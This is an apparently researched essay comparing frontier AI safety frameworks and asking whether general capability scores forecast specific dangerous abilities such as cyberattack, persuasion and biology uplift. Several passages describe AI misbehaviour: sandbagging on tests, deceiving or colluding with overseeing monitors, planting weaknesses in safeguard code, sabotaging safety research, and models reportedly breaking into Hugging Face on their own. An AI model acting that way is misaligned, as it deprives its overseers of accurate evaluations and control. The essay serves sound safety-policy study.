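METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example draft that companies can adapt, describes a fuller version of the alarm for developers whose models are still behind the leaders. The developer starts with cheap public benchmarks in question answering, mathematics and programming. It sets a score on each that is conservatively below what the best models of early 2024 achieved, and together these scores form a "General Capability Threshold". The developer also sets separate low thresholds for tests related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research,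 and checks that it has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these conditions, the developer notifies its chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of its staff. It also starts expensive testing for dangerous capabilities and adopts safeguards if the results warrant them. It repeats the testing at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computation of the last one tested. This lets a small company avoid paying for specialist evaluations until its models are good enough for the results to matter.

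METR's draft uses a generic threshold to trigger tests for a list of specific hazards. The list covers assistance with chemical and biological weapons, advanced cyberattack and automated AI research, and leaves a blank for additions. An unlisted hazard is tested only if someone adds it. METR also sometimes lets a developer argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it is less capable overall than a model that has already been tested. That argument assumes dangerous abilities rise with general ability, and METR warns that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities.

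### Why OpenAI kept only self-improvement

In April 2025 OpenAI split its autonomy category into three. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and "autonomous replication and adaptation" became research categories, which OpenAI would study without setting thresholds. It said that it used different tests for self-improvement, and that its threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive.

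OpenAI's document described the danger from self-improvement as a hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities, which could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". This is the acceleration argument, and it does not fit easily with the five criteria introduced in the same document.

- Plausible: OpenAI can describe the path to faster research, but it calls the consequences after that hard to predict.
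- Measurable: tests can track research skill, but nobody can say how closely research skill tracks a harm that remains unspecified.
- Severe: very fast progress could probably lead to harm on the scale OpenAI requires, although the scenario depends on the missing part of the path.
- Net new: fully automated AI research is beyond existing tools.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: OpenAI calls the risk "potentially irremediable".

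Self-improvement meets OpenAI's criteria if the company counts faster AI research as a sufficient pathway to harm without specifying the final harm. Autonomous replication might also have met them under an equally lenient reading, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a model able to replicate and survive would be very difficult to control. OpenAI could reply that it can test research engineering on its staff's everyday work, whereas nobody has comparably good evidence about how a self-copying model would behave in the world.

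OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication made the company more likely to exclude it from its tracked categories. The definition counted only severe harm that a self-sustaining model would cause without using abilities those categories covered, such as hacking or biological expertise. That leaves mostly harm by routes OpenAI does not track, and a developer will find it hard to write a mature threat model for those. A generic category might be useful against unlisted hazards because it does not specify a path to harm, but a rule that requires a clear path will tend to exclude it for the same reason.

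OpenAI gave the High and Critical levels of self-improvement different purposes. It presents High as an early milestone, by which the company should have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. High therefore serves as a warning about Critical. Reaching Critical halts further development. A halt is one of the few measures that can limit hazards nobody has identified, but it only affects models OpenAI has not yet built, not earlier ones that people are already using.

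Long-range autonomy still had a secondary role in OpenAI's framework after April 2025. OpenAI suggested requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model with this ability and a High or Critical rating in any tracked category. OpenAI may also argue that a misaligned model would be safe because it cannot carry out tasks on its own, so a low estimate of autonomy can remove the need for other protections.

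That role led to a dispute in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity, and that in February critics accused the company of omitting the misalignment safeguards it had promised for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

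The published framework gives some support to both readings. OpenAI attached the phrase to one of the two risks it described for that threshold, but listed the safeguard without any condition. In July, after OpenAI models reportedly spent days operating on their own while breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project argued that the missing condition was plainly met. A research category has no fixed threshold, so outsiders had no agreed standard for checking either side's claim.

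### AI research automation as the main generic category

While OpenAI was narrowing its list, Anthropic expanded the role of AI research automation in its policy. Version 2.1 separated two thresholds, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work and the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them.

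In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this generic threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. That doubt led Anthropic to examine a particular danger, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

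Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. Version 3.0 requires roadmaps of detailed safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. In the 2026 versions, Anthropic explains that AI research automation could cause all the threats on its list "(and more)" to develop quickly. The words "and more" are the closest the company comes to saying that a generic category concerns hazards it has not listed. Of the three conditions for coverage, they support only dependence.

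Anthropic also tests AI research before other kinds of research for the practical reason that AI research is easier for it to assess. This reasoning is close to Karnofsky's case for using such tests as an early warning of research ability in other fields, and it depends on how closely skill in AI research follows skill in, say, chemistry.

Anthropic had to clarify the threshold within weeks. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. This could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the rate of capability improvement. That measure is more relevant to unlisted hazards, because new dangers arrive with new capabilities. But it probably gives a later warning, since progress also depends on computing power and may not double when researchers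 become twice as productive. It is also hard to observe in a single model, which helps to explain why Anthropic based its November 2026 declaration partly on models it expected to build.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework, sharpening the definitions of its "critical capability levels" (thresholds) to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also extended its safety reviews for the most advanced levels of AI research automation to apply before large-scale internal use as well as before public release. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Google DeepMind says it applies safety and security measures as part of normal development, before a model reaches a critical level. This reduces its reliance on any one threshold triggering a response in time.

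In its 2026 *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a revision of its earlier policy, Meta made general abilities a reason for testing and added a way to search for new hazards. The framework covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. For each threat scenario, Meta identifies the abilities that would make it possible and does more testing when models progress in those abilities. For example, Meta would typically test a model for cyber risk once it can code to a certain standard.

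For hazards outside the three areas, Meta holds workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new routes to them, and designs new tests for whatever the workshops find. It also runs threat-modelling exercises to judge whether models with new capabilities may pose novel risks. This gives the alarm claim a procedure, which METR's template does not. But Meta sets no score that would trigger the search. Its staff decide when a capability is new enough to warrant one, so the alarm depends on staff noticing the capability.

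### OpenAI's rewrite

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not finished the update in August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have reached that level for cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Its separate governance document for regulators does not replace the framework, since OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as still the foundation of its approach.

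The safeguards OpenAI adopted in the meantime suggest a change of approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes new monitoring that examines a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and it adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

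That rule applies to any very capable model, whether or not anyone has connected it with a particular weapon or crime, and calls for monitoring everything the model does in training. Of the rules in these policies, it comes closest in practice to the coverage claim. Someone still has to decide what counts as worrying behaviour, because the monitors need examples or definitions to work from. Monitoring can also start too late. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

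OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, goes further, arguing that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match their rigour, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

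By the time OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are adequate for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. Because the stage of development triggers the review, a model is reviewed even if it has crossed no threshold. Reviewers can still overlook a hazard, but low scores in every category are no longer enough to clear a model.

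### What crossing each threshold triggers

The reasons developers give for these categories matter less than the measures that follow when a model crosses a threshold. The table compares those measures and covers one kind of unlisted harm, which arises from customers' ordinary use of a released model.

| Developer and trigger | What follows | Effect on an unlisted harm from ordinary product use |
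|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: early signs of self-copying | Stronger security, controls on internal use, misuse detection, expert testing before release | Some, if the detection or testing happens to catch it |
| OpenAI, 2023: High autonomy | Stronger security; no release until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium | Prevents it until release |
| OpenAI, 2023: Critical autonomy | No further capability work until safeguards reduce the risk to High | Prevents it until release |
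| Anthropic, 2024: software tasks of two to eight hours | Review of the hazard list | None unless the review finds the hazard |
| METR, draft: general benchmark scores | Fuller tests for listed hazards | None unless the developer adds the hazard to the list |
| Anthropic, 2025: automation of entry-level AI research | Affirmative case on misalignment risks | Little, unless the harm comes from misalignment |
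| OpenAI, 2025: High self-improvement | Security controls | None |
| OpenAI, 2025: Critical self-improvement | Halt to development until it specifies adequate safeguards | Prevents it in later models only |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: advanced AI research automation | Safety review before release and before large-scale internal use | Depends on what the reviewers consider |
| Meta, 2026: abilities that enable a listed threat | Further tests for that threat | None |
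| OpenAI, August 2026: general capability at or above GPT-5.6 Sol | Continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning | None directly, since it applies to training |

Most of the measures address theft, misbehaviour inside the company or the pace of further development. That is reasonable for the dangers that developers associate with AI research automation, but it leaves a gap when a legitimate customer causes harm with a model that works as designed. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is the clearest example.

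OpenAI's rules were stricter on this point in 2023. A model then rated High for autonomy if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase and take a significant step towards improving itself. The 2025 standard is similar, requiring a model to be as useful to every member of the research staff as a mid-career research engineer. But the 2023 rating would have held back release, while the 2025 rating requires only security controls.

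The change has a fair defence. A company has little reason to withhold a good research assistant from customers if research skill is not dangerous in their hands. OpenAI could add that a model this capable would probably also reach High in biology or cybersecurity, which would trigger safeguards against misuse. This second argument needs evidence that dangerous abilities rise together, and those safeguards would protect against an unlisted hazard only if a refusal or filter designed for weapons also happened to block it.

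### Hazards that developers added later

Developers have since added four hazards that were missing from one or more of the 2023 frameworks. A rough check on generic categories is to ask whether the 2023 autonomy thresholds would have drawn attention to these hazards. The sample is small, and people were already discussing all four in some form, so these are hazards that developers had left out or treated as part of something else. The sample also cannot include hazards that nobody has noticed yet.

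Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation as a category in 2025, and OpenAI returned to it in its 2026 governance document. When OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, Mowshowitz pointed out that other companies' similar frameworks had no such category. A company that relied on autonomy alone would probably have had no warning of this hazard. OpenAI's 2023 scale compared a model's persuasive power with newspaper opinion pieces and one-to-one conversations, and a model can write either without planning a long series of actions. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium on that scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Autonomy would matter more if a model ran an influence campaign by itself, but people can run a campaign and use the model only for the writing.

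OpenAI added sandbagging as a research category in April 2025. The 2023 autonomy levels would not have flagged it, because a model can deliberately give poor answers on a test without acting independently. When a model hides its abilities, the warnings from every other category also become less reliable.

In 2023, OpenAI planned to test versions of its models that it had specially trained for a dangerous task, which might have revealed hidden abilities. It also placed tests of deception under persuasion, although its levels in that category measured only how convincing a model's content was. Its 2025 framework addresses concealment more directly, saying that OpenAI would use a testing method that overcomes it or, failing that, assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

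**Undermining safeguards** is another of the 2025 research categories. OpenAI's examples include deception, collusion with the AI models that oversee a system, and planting weaknesses in a safeguard's code. The autonomy thresholds cover this hazard better. A model at the 2023 High level could work on a production codebase, which takes roughly the skill needed to plant a weakness there, so the threshold would probably have been reached at about the right time. It might have been reached too late for collusion, which could need only a few well-chosen messages between models. In either case the response would have been a poor fit, because OpenAI's hold applied to outside release and its staff could have kept using the model on the code at risk.

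Anthropic's first policy warned that autonomous systems might act against their designers' intentions, but its threshold measured the ability to replicate, gather resources and survive in the outside world. A model would need none of these abilities to sabotage its developer's safety research, so one that failed the replication tests might still have the access and skill to do so unnoticed.

The later threshold for AI research automation was a better guide. In 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and it published a report on sabotage, a hazard that its 2023 thresholds had not measured. Of the four cases, this one best supports the claim that such thresholds can serve as alarms for unlisted hazards. But Anthropic had already said that the case it would have to write would be about misalignment, so the alarm concerned a danger it knew about. Anthropic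 has since adopted a sabotage threshold that depends on how people use a model, which no test of autonomy could measure.

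## Whether general ability predicts specific dangerous abilities

Researchers can check the dependence and timing conditions only for dangers they already know how to measure, not for unnamed hazards. If skill at hacking, persuasion and laboratory biology rises in step with general test scores, an unknown dangerous ability plausibly would too. If it doesn't, developers have less reason to rely on general scores to predict unfamiliar abilities.

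### How one factor emerges from many scores

Suppose a researcher has a table of scores for 30 models on 12 benchmarks, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. She rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores do not dominate. She then uses principal component analysis to find the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. If all its weights are positive, a model that does well on it tends to do well on every benchmark, and researchers treat it as a measure of general capability. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation.

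How much of the variation the first component captures depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same positive value *r*, its share is

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

With 12 uncorrelated benchmarks, the first principal component would explain 1/12 of the variance in scores, or about 8%. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7, it would explain about 73%.

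Real benchmarks are much closer to the second case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

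Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the same data. The first component captured about half the variation and weighted the benchmarks positively and fairly evenly. The second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". The remaining components were about as large as random data would produce.

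About half of the variation between models remains unexplained. Some of it is measurement noise, and some comes from gaps in the table, which the analysis filled with estimates from similar models. But some could also come from a dangerous ability that varies independently of general ability.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics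 as a result.

If the link between general and specific abilities is deep, a danger nobody has thought of would rise with the general score. If the link is contingent, the danger would rise only where developers had invested in something close to it. A hazard that drew on commercial skills such as coding might then arrive ahead of the general trend, and one that drew on skills nobody trains might lag far behind.

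### Hazardous knowledge follows the general factor

The main earlier evidence on dangerous abilities comes from a paper with a different aim. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether benchmarks sold as measures of safety really measured something separate from capability. They extracted a general capability score from 12 benchmarks and correlated it with each safety benchmark across 26 chat models. The general component captured 70.8% of the variation in the capability benchmarks. (Those benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average, for which the formula above gives 70%.)

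Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with general capability. Three of the benchmarks tested hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They inverted these scores so that a higher number meant a safer model, and found correlations with general capability of −87.5%, −81.1% and −86.0%. More capable models therefore tended to know more that could help an attacker. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%.

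Scores on tests of behaviour were less closely related to general capability. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had correlations with capability between −28% and −43%. A general score therefore predicts what a model knows better than it predicts whether the model's safeguards will hold.

Even if general capability and a dangerous ability have a correlation of 85%, a threshold on general capability can trip too late. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the level where a typical model acquires the dangerous ability. About half of the models at that level will already have it, because they are better at the dangerous task than their general score predicts. To reduce that share to 5%, the developer has to set the threshold lower. The table shows how much lower, in standard deviations of general capability across the models compared. It assumes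 a linear relationship with normally distributed errors.

| Correlation with general capability | Variation in the dangerous ability that general capability explains | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 72% | 1.0 |
| 0.73 | 53% | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 2.8 |

In Ren and colleagues' data, one standard deviation on the capability score is about 2.9 points, most of the 3.5-point gap between Meta's Llama-3 8B and the much larger Llama-3 70B. So even for hazardous knowledge, which follows general capability closely, a safe threshold would have to trigger earlier by most of that gap. For an unlisted hazard, nobody knows which row of the table applies.

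Two later findings suggest that these correlations overstate how well a general score would work in practice. One is that models released years apart rank in the same order on almost any test, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason for caution about its own figures. A developer usually compares a new model with one from a few months earlier, and models released that close together might rank differently on different benchmarks.

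The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 by period. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. That share fell to 80% for models from the following six months and to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. A second factor seemed to separate deep search, where reasoning models excel, from broad recall.

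Krakauer calls his results provisional, and the last figure rests on only four models. With four models, three components account for all the variation, so the first would account for a large share even if the scores were random. Once most models score near the maximum on older benchmarks, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which could make the general factor appear to shrink even if the models' abilities had not diverged.

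Earlier studies also disagreed on the number of factors. Krakauer cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts this result with a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. That choice limits all such analyses, because a factor can summarise only the abilities that the tests measure.

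### Cyberattack moved ahead of its trend

In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which measures how long a hacking task AI models can complete alone. The tasks are self-contained, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each task, timing experts on over a third of them. It then calculated each model's time horizon, here the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

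In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A developer relying on the first estimate would have expected models to handle tasks nearly three times as long after a year, and one relying on the second would have expected nearly six times. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Under AISI's limit on how much text a model could process per task, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

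The Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, rose in 2026 at about the same pace as it had since late 2024. Someone watching only that index would have seen no sign that cyber ability was speeding up.

That is less damaging to the case for general measures than it looks, for two reasons. First, before the jump, AISI's cyber trend was close to the trend in general software tasks, for which AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data. Hacking depends heavily on software skill, so the dependence condition seems to hold. Second, the two measures use different scales. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score, and where the curve is steep, a small gain in the index corresponds to a large gain on the benchmark. Cyber ability may therefore have kept its usual relationship to general ability while passing through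 a steep part of the curve. Either way, for a developer with a general threshold, the dangerous ability would arrive sooner than a steady index suggested.

The size of the jump is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks are that long, those tasks have few human timings, and the newest models are near the limit of what the test can measure. AISI also could not yet tell whether these models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

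AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, in which a model that already has access to a small, undefended company network tries to take it over. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved one of these networks in 6 of 10 attempts, and was the first model to solve the other, in 3 of 10. It did better than an earlier version that AISI had tested before its release, so a dangerous ability can improve notably without a new model. Models also did better when AISI let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI thought a higher limit would probably improve results further. So how dangerous a model is at hacking depends partly on how much an attacker is willing to spend, which a general score measured at a fixed budget does not reflect.

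### Persuasion depends on more than scale

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, but researchers have since separated the causes of persuasive ability more thoroughly than those of most dangerous abilities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a percentage scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

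Researchers wanted to separate the effect of a model's scale, meaning the computation spent on its initial training, from that of post-training, the further training that shapes how it behaves. They gave open models of very different sizes identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 percentage points of persuasion among these models and 1.59 points across all the models studied. Larger models were more persuasive, as the idea of a general factor predicts.

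Post-training could affect persuasiveness more than scale does. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in scale but with different post-training, differed by 3.50 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times the computation to gain as much from scale alone. The newer version also persuaded people more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which Hackenburg and colleagues believed to be considerably larger.

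This comparison shows that persuasiveness can vary independently of scale, but not quite that it can vary independently of general ability. OpenAI's newer post-training may have improved GPT-4o at many other things too, in which case its score on a general benchmark would also have risen. Another experiment separates the two more cleanly. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

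This method raised the persuasiveness of the open models by 2.32 points on average. Llama3.1-8B, a small model that runs on modest hardware, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method did not change the Llama model itself, so its results on a mathematics or science test would have been the same as before, and no sensible threshold for general ability would have caught the increase. The method added only 0.63 points on average to the leading commercial models.

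The effect also depended on the instructions given to the model. It was 10.60 points when the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, 27% more than the 8.34 points when they told them only to be as persuasive as possible. Any user can write such an instruction after the developer has finished testing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing AI with skilled people. In one, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked participants to give part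 of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. They think the advantage came from the volume of information, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. The models had the same general ability in both conditions, but a limit on length and speed that any company could build into a product removed their advantage.

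These effects are far from catastrophic. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically about ten months after the conversations on political issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and people might not give a chatbot that much attention elsewhere. OpenAI may be right to leave persuasion off its list. But if persuasion were a severe danger, general ability would be a poor way to tell which models posed it.

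### Biology, where test scores overstated practical help

In cyber and persuasion, models became more dangerous than a general measure would have suggested. In biology, the best experiment suggests they were less dangerous than such a measure would imply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

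Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Models at the time already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Yet participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI thought less of AI's help as the weeks went by.

So few people in the trial finished that, even if AI had doubled the completion rate, the difference would probably have gone undetected. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The most reasonable reading is that AI gave a modest benefit and that a very large one is unlikely.

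AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and programming problems in biology, with models from the same period. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The study had only 57 participants. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

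AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers tests of more than 30 systems, contains more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, and its internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a protocol is closer to the written problems than to two months of work at a bench, which may explain much of the difference from the trial.

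A developer that infers biological danger from a general score has to make several inferences. General ability predicts hazardous knowledge well, and novices can use AI's knowledge to solve problems on paper. The trial suggests that the connection weakens when someone has to do the physical work, though it tested models from mid-2025 and is weak evidence about the danger from later ones. It shows that a model can score high even when causing harm also requires something the test doesn't measure, such as manual skill. In that case the model crosses a general threshold before it is dangerous, which costs the developer money and delays useful products but leaves nobody unprotected.

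### Narrow models outside the general factor

All these analyses compare models that attempt many kinds of task, but some AI systems do only one. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human players of the board game go. It would have had no score on most of the benchmarks in a general index.

Biological design models are a more serious case. They are trained on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict the properties of molecules or propose new ones. They have uses in medicine, but some could also help a skilled person design something harmful. Such a model doesn't need to hold a conversation, write software or plan, and it may have no autonomy, because a scientist directs the work.

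Neither autonomy tests nor tests of AI research would detect a danger from a narrow scientific model, however low the developer set its thresholds. Frontier safety frameworks would usually miss it anyway, because they apply to general-purpose models. Most developers already list biological weapons, but a narrow model in another science could similarly contribute to a harm that no developer lists. General models may eventually become able to choose and operate narrow tools for people who lack the expertise. Tests could then detect some of this danger, but only if they covered a general model together with those tools.

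### What a general score can forecast

A general ability score is most useful for comparing models whose scores are far apart. If a new model scores much higher than its predecessor, its developer can assume that it knows more about pathogens and software weaknesses, and should test for both. The score is much less useful for predicting when a particular ability will become dangerous. It also does not account for changes people make to the model afterwards, such as adding a system that picks its most persuasive replies.

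Supporters of generic categories could answer that uneven progress is a reason to track general ability more closely. Nobody knows which ability will jump next, so a measure that responds to all of them a little may be the best warning available. Measuring more often would also reveal jumps sooner.

This is partly right, because a developer can use general scores to decide when to run more expensive tests, as in METR's draft policy, and the improvement in Mythos Preview between two versions is a good reason to test more often than once per release. But measuring general ability more often or more accurately would not make it a better predictor of a dangerous ability that varies for other reasons. The margins in the table above already assume that the developer knows a model's general score perfectly, so they come entirely from differences between models with the same score.

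A better response to uneven progress is for a developer to use the general score to predict a model's result on every test it runs, and to investigate any result well above the prediction, whether or not the test concerns a listed hazard. Unlike the general score alone, this could reveal a single ability that had improved faster than the rest. It requires a wide range of tests, including odd ones with no obvious connection to harm. To learn whether the general factor is deep or contingent, Epoch AI similarly suggests finding a benchmark of some unusual skill and checking whether scores on it rise and fall with scores on the others. But outsiders cannot tell which skills are unusual for a model, because they do not know what was in its training data. Developers do know, so they are best placed to run this test.

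## How tests of autonomy and AI research automation have worked as warnings

A threshold gives warning only if developers can measure the ability behind it. For autonomy and AI research, developers began with tests with a fixed pass mark. Outside researchers then estimated the length of the tasks a model could finish, and by 2026 Anthropic was judging how fast its research as a whole was progressing. The later measures came closer to measuring what developers feared, but they were harder to apply and easier to dispute.

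### An alarm set to trip early

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic planned to test for autonomy with tasks that would each take a competent expert roughly two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing at least half of the tasks would count as a warning. Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, one of which was an ordinary programming job, adding a feature to an open-source web library.

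One success in ten sounds like a poor result, but Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve such a model easily until it succeeded far more often. The low bar makes the alarm sensitive. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its tries at every task. It fails all ten tries at a given task with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.349, so it passes the task 65.1% of the time. To trip the alarm it must pass at least three of the five tasks, and the chance of that is

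10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The same calculation for other success rates gives these results:

| Success on each try | Chance of passing a given task | Chance of tripping the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model that fails nine times out of ten would therefore probably trigger a warning. If Anthropic tested such a model in two separate rounds, there would be only about a 5% chance that both rounds missed it.

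The calculation assumes the tasks are equally hard for the model, which is unlikely. A model that succeeds on 25% of tries at two tasks and never succeeds at the other three also has an average success rate of 10%, but it can pass at most two tasks, so it will never trigger the alarm. With only five tasks, the result depends heavily on which five Anthropic picks.

Anthropic took other precautions against missing a dangerous model. It allowed about $1,000 of computing per try, roughly the cost of an expert's working day, and planned to use versions of the model that would not refuse the tasks. Staff would read the records of failed attempts to check whether the test setup had caused the failures. Anthropic also planned to repeat the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computation.

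Anthropic promised to pause training and study the model if the test gave a warning before stronger safeguards were ready. But if it then concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training. That is reasonable for a first attempt, though it means that Anthropic's first response to a warning might be to change the test.

Anthropic did not follow the design exactly. In October 2024 it reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks without first amending the policy, finished its latest tests three days late, and run some of them without basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason in steps. It judged that the added risk was minimal. That month it also stopped using the test as an automatic trigger. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place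 while it learned more about the threats, and had since decided that the level of autonomy it had chosen did not warrant stronger safeguards.

### Measuring how long a task a model can finish

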